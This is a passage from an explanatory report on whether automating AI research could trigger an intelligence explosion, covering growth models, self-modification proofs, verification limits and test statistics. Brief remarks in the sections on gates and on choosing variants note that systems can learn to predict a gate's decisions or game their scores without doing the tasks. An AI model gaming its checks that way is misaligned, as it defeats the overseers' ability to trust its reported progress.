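The derivation treats λ as a constant, so there is no limit to how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. If λ were 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. An improvement that now takes nine months would then take less than seven hours, though the experiments needed for it might take longer than that to run.

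Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, objects to this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test an improvement before deciding what to try next. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten each experiment.

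Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can usefully contribute at once. Better tools raise this ceiling. One example is software that divides a project among many AI agents and combines their results. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

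This means that returns to research above 1 no longer guarantee an explosion on fixed inputs, though returns below 1 still rule one out. Trammell suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to see when the extra agents stop helping.

He also suggests that AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they also have the same biases, and he thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

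Another difficulty is that the Jones-based model counts only the quantity of research labour. Ord notes that the supply of labour explodes in this model, not intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli thinks it could also be too optimistic, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

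Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. People do the tasks that AI can't. The results depend on how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others, which Tadepalli expresses as a number between 0 (not at all) and 1.

At a value of 0, automating nine-tenths of the tasks makes research at most ten times as productive, even with unlimited AI labour. This is the same limit as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Tadepalli's own calibration uses 0.61, which gives a limit of about 370 times with nine-tenths of the tasks automated and about six times with half. Efficiency gains alone would eventually reach this kind of limit.

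Capability gains alone also fail because the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. Suppose AI could do every research task, but the company's chips supported only ten times as much work as its human staff. The same chips would have to cover all the tasks, so staff and AI together could be at most eleven times as productive as the staff alone.

In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, and the smaller return determines the outcome. The share of research tasks that only people can do falls towards zero but never reaches it, so AI research is never fully automated. Growth can still accelerate if that share falls fast enough. A forecast of the date of full automation could therefore miss the start of the acceleration.

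### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

With an equation of the form k × A^r, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If the rate of improvement is instead A × log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising with A, so growth is still faster than exponential. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every date.

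The two cases differ in how fast the doubling time shrinks. In the A × log A case, the hundredth doubling still takes about three and a half days, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. With r at 1.5, the hundredth doubling takes about 23 billionths of a second.

Growth like A × log A might occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew and shared its results. In a smooth equation, this is possible only under narrow conditions, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could make growth slower than A × log A.

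Ord argues that growth of this kind becomes much more likely when you account for the generation time, which is the time one cycle of improvement takes. In a smooth equation, each small gain contributes to further improvement immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work before the gain can help with the next round.

Suppose the first round takes 6 months, the next takes 3, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 12 months, so even a gain of one point per round would take the score to infinity by the end of the year.

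Now suppose that every round takes 3 months. Each round adds a finite gain, and only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so A never becomes infinite. It can still grow faster than exponentially. If A starts at 2 and each round squares it, A goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year.

By Ord's theorem, a singularity requires both that the rounds of improvement add up to a finite time and that the gains add up to an infinite amount. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on, each being 6 months divided by the number of the round, their lengths approach zero, but their total has no limit.

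The idea that each round of improvement could take less time than the last goes back at least to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on computers whose speed they kept doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and their speed would become infinite after four years. He left out the increasing amounts of labour and capital that faster chips had required.

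If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the times soon become implausibly short. In the series that starts with 6 months, the twentieth generation takes about thirty seconds. An AI might rewrite its own instructions in that time, but it could hardly train a large model. Ord thinks the fastest loops improve too small a part of the system to go far by themselves. By contrast, designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

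He expects progress in an explosion to start at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve, then speed up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach the minimum generation time, they can't get any shorter, so progress would settle into a much faster exponential. It would finally level off as the system approached some limit, such as the best that neural networks can do or the information available in the training data.

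Doubling times can hide this minimum. In the example where A squares every three months, it doubles eight times in the fourth round, about once every eleven days, while the generation time hasn't changed. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that growth can be fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

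### The strength of a loop with several links

In the equation based on Jones's model, a gain in efficiency directly increases research labour. In a real company, the effect passes through two links, from efficiency to capability and from capability back to research. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input.

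The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5 per cent, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Efficiency also affects later gains directly. If that effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9, and percentage growth gradually slows. If the effect of capability on research rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the total would be 1.14, and growth would accelerate.

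This total is the growth exponent r at the current level of efficiency. The Jones-based equation is a special case in which the direct elasticity is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that the elasticities stay constant, so the exponent can be above 1 this year and below 1 next year. They also express the condition as a threshold based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with each additional point having to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

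Because the elasticities multiply, a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop. For instance, a shortage of chips for experiments weakens the link from capability to algorithmic improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data and computing power for experiments as limits that could slow software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach to explain why improving one component leads only to a spurt. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 on each of two necessary processes, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, which nearly doubles overall efficiency. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 50.5, raising overall efficiency by just 9 per cent. The spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the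 other process.

They expect the largest spurts where checking a result takes little time and compute. A company can quickly find out whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but it may need many training runs to find out whether a new model design is better.

A similar calculation shows how the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms could accelerate without broad abilities doing so. The effect on broad abilities depends on how much they improve with each efficiency gain, and whether that amount is falling. Suppose the growth exponent for efficiency is 1.2, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad ability by 0.3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad ability subtracts 0.3 from 1.2, which gives 0.9, below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. Efficiency then grows at a rising percentage rate while growth in broad ability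 slows.

The share could fall because much recent training works best when a program can check the answer. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at tasks without a clear way to grade the result. But the division between narrow and broad is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that easily checked tasks include much of mathematics and most programming, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy. Progress could also spread to other tasks in time.

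### Revenue and chips

These loops all run on a fixed stock of chips and leave out the economic loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the software and economic loops can together sustain acceleration even if none could alone. Suppose the loops' contributions must total more than 1 for progress to accelerate. If the software loop contributes 0.7, revenue spent on training chips and data contributes 0.2, and revenue spent on research chips contributes another 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

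*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory behind this calculation. It models an economy in which research in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if task automation advances fast enough.

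The six years apply only to the simulation and don't predict when output would become infinite. The more informative result is that a little automation elsewhere can contribute to an explosion when software research is also automated. Automation outside research also matters in the growth models Trammell and Korinek review, where fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, dramatically raises economic growth even without automated research.

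The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or produces more chips. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements, not outputs of a model. Chip production has the highest probability but depends most on building factories, so it could also take the longest to get started.

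If more chips are driving the acceleration, it doesn't meet the definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which holds hardware fixed.

### Gain, hardness and delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines the strength of the feedback with the delay before it takes effect. The model has four main quantities. Gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. Hardness is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Delay is the time an improvement takes to produce a better research system.

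Gain times closure, divided by hardness, gives a reproduction number that works like the k of a nuclear reactor, so the critical value is again 1. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, which connects this number directly to the Jones-based equation. If AI does all the research and none of the gain is lost, the gain is λ, the hardness is β, and the reproduction number is λ/β, the returns to research.

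In Burtsev's model, the delay limits the speed of the feedback but doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can double at most once every six months, however many people and chips the company adds. More people and chips make progress faster, but in the basic version of the model they leave the reproduction number unchanged, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the feedback has become self-amplifying.

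Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which progress becomes harder as it approaches a fixed ceiling. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway to the ceiling, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four-fifths of the way. The simulations with feedback all use a six-month delay and differ only in gain. The reproduction numbers in this table are the highest values his formula gives.

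| Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The feedback has a large effect even when it never becomes self-amplifying. With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number stays far below 1, but superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a gain of 3, the reproduction number exceeds 1 only between roughly a tenth and three-tenths of the way to the ceiling, well before AGI. The later stage still shrinks from 72 years to about 12, because the system keeps the capability it gained and the weaker feedback continues to help.

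The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys and chose the other main values, which nobody has measured directly, to show different kinds of behaviour. A new method could also raise the ceiling and start another period of amplification.

He also applies the model to companies that learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements at the same company and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on one company's internal data could miss this.

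### What the equations assume and cannot show

An equation with a constant exponent assumes that the exponent will stay the same for systems nobody has built yet. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its behaviour at every level of A, but measurements cover only the levels reached so far. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation's form, such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. An exponent above 1 over some range is still evidence for continued acceleration, and the evidence is stronger if the exponent has been rising and the generation time can still fall.

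Growth exponents close to 1 are hard to tell apart early on, but small differences between them lead to very different outcomes. Suppose three systems start with A and k at 1 and have growth exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After one year, they have reached 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9, which a noisy test could easily fail to distinguish. After three years, they are at 14, 20 and 35. After ten years, the system with an exponent of 0.9 has improved about a thousandfold, the one with an exponent of 1 has improved 22,000-fold, and the one with an exponent of 1.1 has reached infinity.

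The models also rely on their builders' assumptions about how AI replaces human researchers. Estimates of λ and β from past research are based on what people achieved with the tools they had. Applying them to AI assumes that AI labour contributes to progress in the same way, but AI may be better than people at checking thousands of small changes and worse at deciding which problem to work on.

Each model leaves out some inputs as well. Tadepalli includes the compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute for their experiments or for training their successors, so a shortage of either could stop the process even if his conditions hold. Cunningham and colleagues include all three kinds of compute, but they don't know how well each can substitute for the others or for human labour. Instead of specifying the whole relationship, they use only its elasticity at the current point, which a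 company might be able to measure. Measuring it could show whether the loop is strong enough now, but not how long it will stay that way.

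## What a system can prove or measure about its own improvement

The growth equations treat capability as a number that research increases. A system that changes itself has to select which changes to keep, either by proof or by testing, and keeping bad ones lowers the number. A proof is better where one exists, because it establishes whether a change is good before the system takes any risk.

### Rewriting only on proof

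In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the world and need not be very good, and a proof searcher. Its programmers also give it axioms. These describe what each hardware instruction does and costs, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own starting code. They also define a utility function, a formula for what the machine is trying to maximise, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works as follows:

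1. The problem solver acts while the searcher generates possible rewrites and attempts at proofs.
2. For each rewrite, the searcher tries to prove that switching to it at a particular moment has higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.
4. Until then, the machine keeps its old code and carries on searching.

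The utility of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite that further searching might find. If waiting a week would probably turn up something much better, then waiting has the higher utility, and the system can't prove from consistent axioms that it should switch now. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms and the initial search method. If the axioms are wrong about the world, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful change.

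Some of these proofs could be short. If the machine will run for a long time, making part of the searcher twice as fast will almost certainly save more time than installing the change takes. The machine can prove the change is worth making without calculating its utility with or without the change, since it only has to show which is higher.

Most useful proofs would be much harder to find. The initial searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and the longer a program is, the smaller its share of the time. Suppose the right program has 30 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities. It gets one part in 10^30 of the search time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search takes about 10^33 steps, or about 30 million years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have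 to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

Realistic software also lacks suitable axioms. An AI company might want to know whether a new mix of training data will make a model better at finding bugs. That depends on the values that training will give to billions of weights, and on what users will ask. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, and the machine can add its own observations to its proofs, so it doesn't need to predict everything exactly. But somebody still has to write a formal description of the possible environments that is accurate enough to reason from.

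Even with unlimited computing power, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to ignore some real improvements, because Gödel's results mean that some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt changes without proof, by trying them and measuring the results. The later Darwin Gödel Machine does the same, using test scores instead of proofs.

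### Trusting a successor that reasons as well as you do

A system that relies on proof faces a special difficulty in replacing its own reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. The paper studies agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, which do the same in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor.

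Imagine a machine, A, that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. All its proofs use one set of axioms and rules, T. It wants to build a faster machine, B, that follows the same policy and also uses T. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because the point of building B is to have it think of actions that A hasn't thought of. It needs a general argument, such as this one:

- B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
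- Whatever T proves is true.
- Therefore, B's actions will be safe.

A can't prove the middle step. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2 and that every action is safe, and its proofs would be worthless.

A therefore can't approve B in this way, even though B reasons exactly as A does. It may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. The designers could start with a series of 50 systems, each able to prove the next one sound, but the series would end at the weakest system. Each machine would also be able to prove less than the one that built it.

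Another option is for B to find the proofs and A to verify each one, which is usually much easier than finding it. A then never has to assume that B's reasoning is sound in general, but A also keeps control, and its speed limits how quickly B can act.

Restricting the environment can also help. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some convenient properties of their surroundings. Its example is a network of causes and effects with a specific structure. An agent in an office or on the internet would have trouble proving such properties.

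The most natural way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results in which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, small risks add up over a long chain of handovers. If each handover had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, 100 handovers would have only a 37 per cent chance of all going right.

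The Löbian obstacle limits systems that act only on proof. No AI company develops models under that rule, and people routinely rely on colleagues whose reasoning they can't verify. So the obstacle doesn't prevent self-improvement, but it makes it much harder to guarantee that every later generation will remain trustworthy.

### Why no automatic judge is always right

In many current systems, one program proposes a change and another, the gate, accepts or rejects it. The gate might be a set of software tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

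Their proof uses a simple definition of improvement: a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise. The current program outputs 0. A candidate replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program no better than the current one. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

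As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. They also show that the problem remains if the gate only has to pick one good candidate from a list, or if it can make random choices with a limited error rate. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

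Nobody is likely to write such a candidate by accident. A milder problem is more realistic: a system that has seen enough of the gate's decisions could learn to predict them and produce whatever passes.

The guarantee becomes possible again if the designers limit the number of candidates and how long each test can run. The gate can then test every candidate. A candidate can't run a copy of the gate inside itself and still finish in time, because the gate takes longer than any one candidate is allowed to run. But the guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit.

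Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so its test score is 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5 and every update has met the gate's standard, but the program can now solve only five tasks. This example, which involves no cheating, is Moser and colleagues' construction with small numbers. An occasional retest with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

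A gate that accepts only changes proven to be improvements, as the Gödel machine's does, never accepts a bad change if its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must also miss infinitely many good changes. They don't claim that self-improvement is impossible, and their theorems don't apply to gates that use human input.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers gates that classify changes as safe or dangerous, and requires the permitted risk of accepting a dangerous change to fall with each step. For example, if the risk at step n is 1 per cent divided by n², the total risk stays below 2 per cent however long the process runs, but by the hundredth step the permitted risk is one in a million. A classifier usually gets its error rate that low by also rejecting more useful changes. The paper proves that under schedules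 like this one, a classifier can't stay within the permitted risk and keep accepting useful changes indefinitely. A verifier can do both, accepting useful changes at a steady rate, though such a verifier is hard to get for a large neural network.

A successor's general intelligence is also hard to certify. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with a limited budget can't in general confirm that it or its successor meets a formal definition of general intelligence, because the definition covers tasks the agent hasn't seen. The agent can still get better at the tasks it tries. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats Rice's and Löb's theorems as limits on recursive self-improvement rather than proof that it's impossible.

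### Yampolskiy's list of limits

In 2015, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected the known objections to recursive self-improvement in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. His list includes both theorems and guesses, which deserve different amounts of weight.

| Limit | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No program can test every possible program for intelligence | Follows from Rice's theorem | Testing particular programs |
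| A consistent logical system can't vouch for all its own proofs | Löb's theorem | Accepting successors on other evidence |
| A closed self-improving program gains very little information | A proof by Matt Mahoney | Large gains in speed and skill |
| Matter, energy and the speed of light limit computation | Established physics | Intelligence far above the human level |
| Some problems will only ever have approximate solutions | Depends on an unproven conjecture in computer science | Better approximations |
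| Hidden bugs build up from one generation to the next | Conjecture | Better testing and repair |
| A system may become too complex to understand itself | Conjecture, which he calls the Munchausen obstacle | Improvement without full understanding |
| All self-improving systems converge on the same design | His own "intuition" | Many different designs |

Mahoney's result, which sounds the most damaging, limits how much information a program can add by producing its successors with no outside input. Anyone can describe the millionth version of such a program as "start with the first and repeat a million times". Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, so the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a constant. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of versions.

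But information here means the length of the shortest description, which is a poor guide to ability. The rules of chess fit on a page and, given unlimited time, are enough to work out perfect play. A program that worked out strong play from those rules would have gained almost no information by this measure. The bound also no longer applies once a system runs experiments or reads new data.

Yampolskiy also offers an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could already solve the problem. This argument holds only if time doesn't matter. If a rewrite cuts the time a program needs to solve a problem from a thousand years to an hour, the program has improved in the sense that matters for AI research.

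His longer version, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), has a more useful example, a program that makes other programs faster and can also be run on itself. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. Any method that keeps applying the same set of tricks will eventually run out of places to use them, and the program would have to invent new ones to improve further.

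Yampolskiy doesn't regard his list as conclusive. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he says that a singularity may not happen but leans towards thinking it will.

### How many tests it takes to see a small gain

Without proofs, a system has to test its changes, and detecting a small gain takes many test tasks. Suppose the old and new versions of an AI system each succeed on about half of their tasks, and the developers test each version on a separate random sample of n tasks.

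Chance affects both scores. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference between them, is the square root of (0.25/n + 0.25/n), or √(0.5/n). A common rule is to take a gain seriously if it is at least two standard errors. For a gain of one percentage point, or 0.01, the standard error therefore has to be 0.005:

√(0.5/n) = 0.005, so n = 0.5/0.000025 = 20,000

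Each version has to attempt 20,000 tasks. Even then, if the true gain is exactly one point, the measured gain will reach the threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measurement as to raise it. To detect the gain four times out of five, the developers would need about 40,000 tasks per version.

The number of tasks needed to confirm a gain grows with the inverse square of its size. Confirming a ten-point gain takes 200 tasks per version, a one-point gain takes 20,000, and a gain of a tenth of a point takes two million. When returns diminish, each halving of the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. At half an hour each, 20,000 tasks take 10,000 hours of running time. More chips can shorten the wait but don't reduce the total work.

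*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) gives a similar example from chess. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming a 1 per cent improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the two versions, or about a day on a home computer. Turchin imagines a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. If there are no draws, the standard error in the number of wins is 50, so this result is one standard error above an even score. A new version that was only as good as the old one would do at least this well about one time in six. At the same winning rate, it would take 40,000 games to reach two standard errors above even.

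Some improvements are much easier to measure than others. A model's error at predicting text is averaged over so many words that small differences show up clearly. Pass-or-fail results on long research tasks are much noisier, though those tasks are closer to what a self-improving system needs to be good at. Training runs also differ by chance, so testing a single trained model on more tasks won't remove all the uncertainty about the effect of a change to training.

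Ruling out rare failures also takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. Turchin expects this burden to grow as systems become more complex, because the number of possible internal states rises exponentially with the number of variables. Testers can learn something useful without checking every state, but a more complex system has more states in which a fault could go unnoticed.

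He also points out that a system with superhuman abilities would run out of tasks whose difficulty people already know. It could play against copies of itself, as game-playing programs do. That works well for chess, where the rules determine who won, but there may be no equivalent rules for judging a research plan.

### Testing both versions on the same tasks

Developers can save a lot of work by testing both versions on the same tasks. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't show which is better, and only tasks where the results differ add noise to the comparison.

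Suppose the versions disagree on 4 per cent of tasks, with only the new version succeeding on 2.5 per cent and only the old version on 1.5 per cent. The new version then has a one-point advantage. The standard error is now about √(0.04/n), so the advantage reaches two standard errors after 1,600 tasks instead of 20,000. If the versions disagree on 10 per cent of tasks, the same advantage requires 4,000 tasks.

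Pairing helps most when a change is small and the two versions behave alike. It helps less when a system is completely redesigned, because the new version may succeed and fail on quite different tasks from the old one. Language models also give varying answers to the same question, so even two copies of one model will sometimes disagree.

### Why the best of many variants looks better than it is

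A self-improving system would probably try many variants of itself and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it makes 100 variants that are all exactly as good as the original, with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tests each on 1,000 separate tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will appear to succeed about 54 per cent of the time. If the system did this for ten rounds and added up the winners' apparent gains, it would record about 40 points of progress without having improved at all.

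Usually some variants really are better. Suppose their true success rates have a bell-shaped distribution around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score would then be about 4.7 points above the original's, but only about 1.3 points of that would be real improvement. Choosing the highest-scoring variant is still a good policy, but the system improves much more slowly than its recorded scores suggest.

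The remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Those tasks have to be new each time, because the system gradually fits any test that is used repeatedly to choose winners. Making new tasks of the right difficulty takes money or expert time, so measurement can itself become a bottleneck.

More testing reduces random error but not systematic error. If a variant can get credit for tasks without doing them, it will score just as well on 20,000 tasks as on 200. Experiments have produced systems that game their scores in this way.

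### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Even a system that measured each gain correctly would have trouble telling whether its gains will keep compounding. In its early stages, a logistic curve looks much like an exponential, as its formula shows:

relative growth rate = r × (1 − A/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate, when A is tiny, and K is the ceiling. When A reaches 5 per cent of K, it still grows at 95 per cent of its initial rate, although it can rise to only 20 times its current value.

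The following table compares an exponential that doubles every year with a logistic that has the same underlying rate and a ceiling of 100. Both start at 1.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 96% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 93% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 76% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 61% |
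| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 44% |

If measurements can be off by 10 per cent, the two curves are indistinguishable for the first three years. A system studying its own record has a harder problem, because it must also estimate the underlying growth rate from the same data. An exponential that grows by 95.5 per cent a year fits all the logistic values up to year 3 to within 2 per cent. To reject that exponential at year 3, the system would have to measure its own capability with an error of less than 2 per cent.

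A system can also fail to detect real improvement. Scores on a fixed test flatten out as they approach 100 per cent, even if the ability being tested is still growing. A system that relied on that test might abandon a method that was still working.

The curve is more informative alongside other evidence. A system could record how much computing power each new gain takes, since an increase can reveal diminishing returns even while a growing budget keeps the curve steep. It could also estimate how much further each component could improve, as engineers can for a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity.

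A system that has reached the limit of one method can still improve through others. Turchin divides self-improvement into about 30 kinds, from faster hardware to better learning methods, and argues that returns diminish within each kind but may multiply across them. If each of 30 kinds yielded a single gain of 20 per cent and the gains multiplied fully, the system would become about 240 times as capable. Its overall capability could appear to grow exponentially for a long time, even though every method it had used had levelled off and it was running out of new ones.

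## Historical data on the returns to AI research

One system's record of its own gains is short and noisy, but researchers estimate the returns to research from decades of data on whole fields. Those returns would have to exceed 1 for fully automated research to keep speeding up on fixed hardware.

### Estimates from the economy and from software

The quickest way to estimate the returns to research in a field is to divide the growth rate of its output by the growth rate of its research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied the United States economy and several narrower fields. For the whole economy, they measured output by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated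 workers.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from Bloom and colleagues' data that productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent. That gives returns of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate, from a slightly different method, is 0.32. With returns of 0.3, doubling efficiency takes about ten times the research effort but supplies only twice as many AI researchers, so progress by an AI workforce with returns like these would soon slow down. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Thorstad cites their finding that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

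These numbers assume that research effort drives productivity, but Erdil and colleagues found little support for that in the data. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent data points for estimating how much each factor matters. They could not reject a model in which research effort had no effect on productivity. Someone who already doubts that researcher numbers drive growth therefore has no reason to accept the 0.32, though this doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as ever.

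Counting the right researchers is also hard. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they couldn't count everyone who had worked on the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. In AI, the staff of the leading companies can grow much faster than the worldwide number of people working on machine learning, so counting only the companies' staff will give a lower estimate of the returns.

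Computer chess has better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record both its rating and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency, meaning how much less computing the program needs to play equally well. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so a simple estimate of the returns, the ratio of the two growth rates, is 2.4. When the researchers fitted a full model to the ups and downs of both series, the estimate was only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Returns in chess may therefore be just below the critical value of 1, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out returns of 1.

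The simple ratio was wrong by a factor of three because it is reliable only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. It overstates the returns if progress slows during the period and understates them if progress speeds up. Most estimates for AI use the simple ratio, usually over a few years in which company staff grew unusually fast.

Erdil and colleagues had only one overall figure for progress in each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject.

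| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
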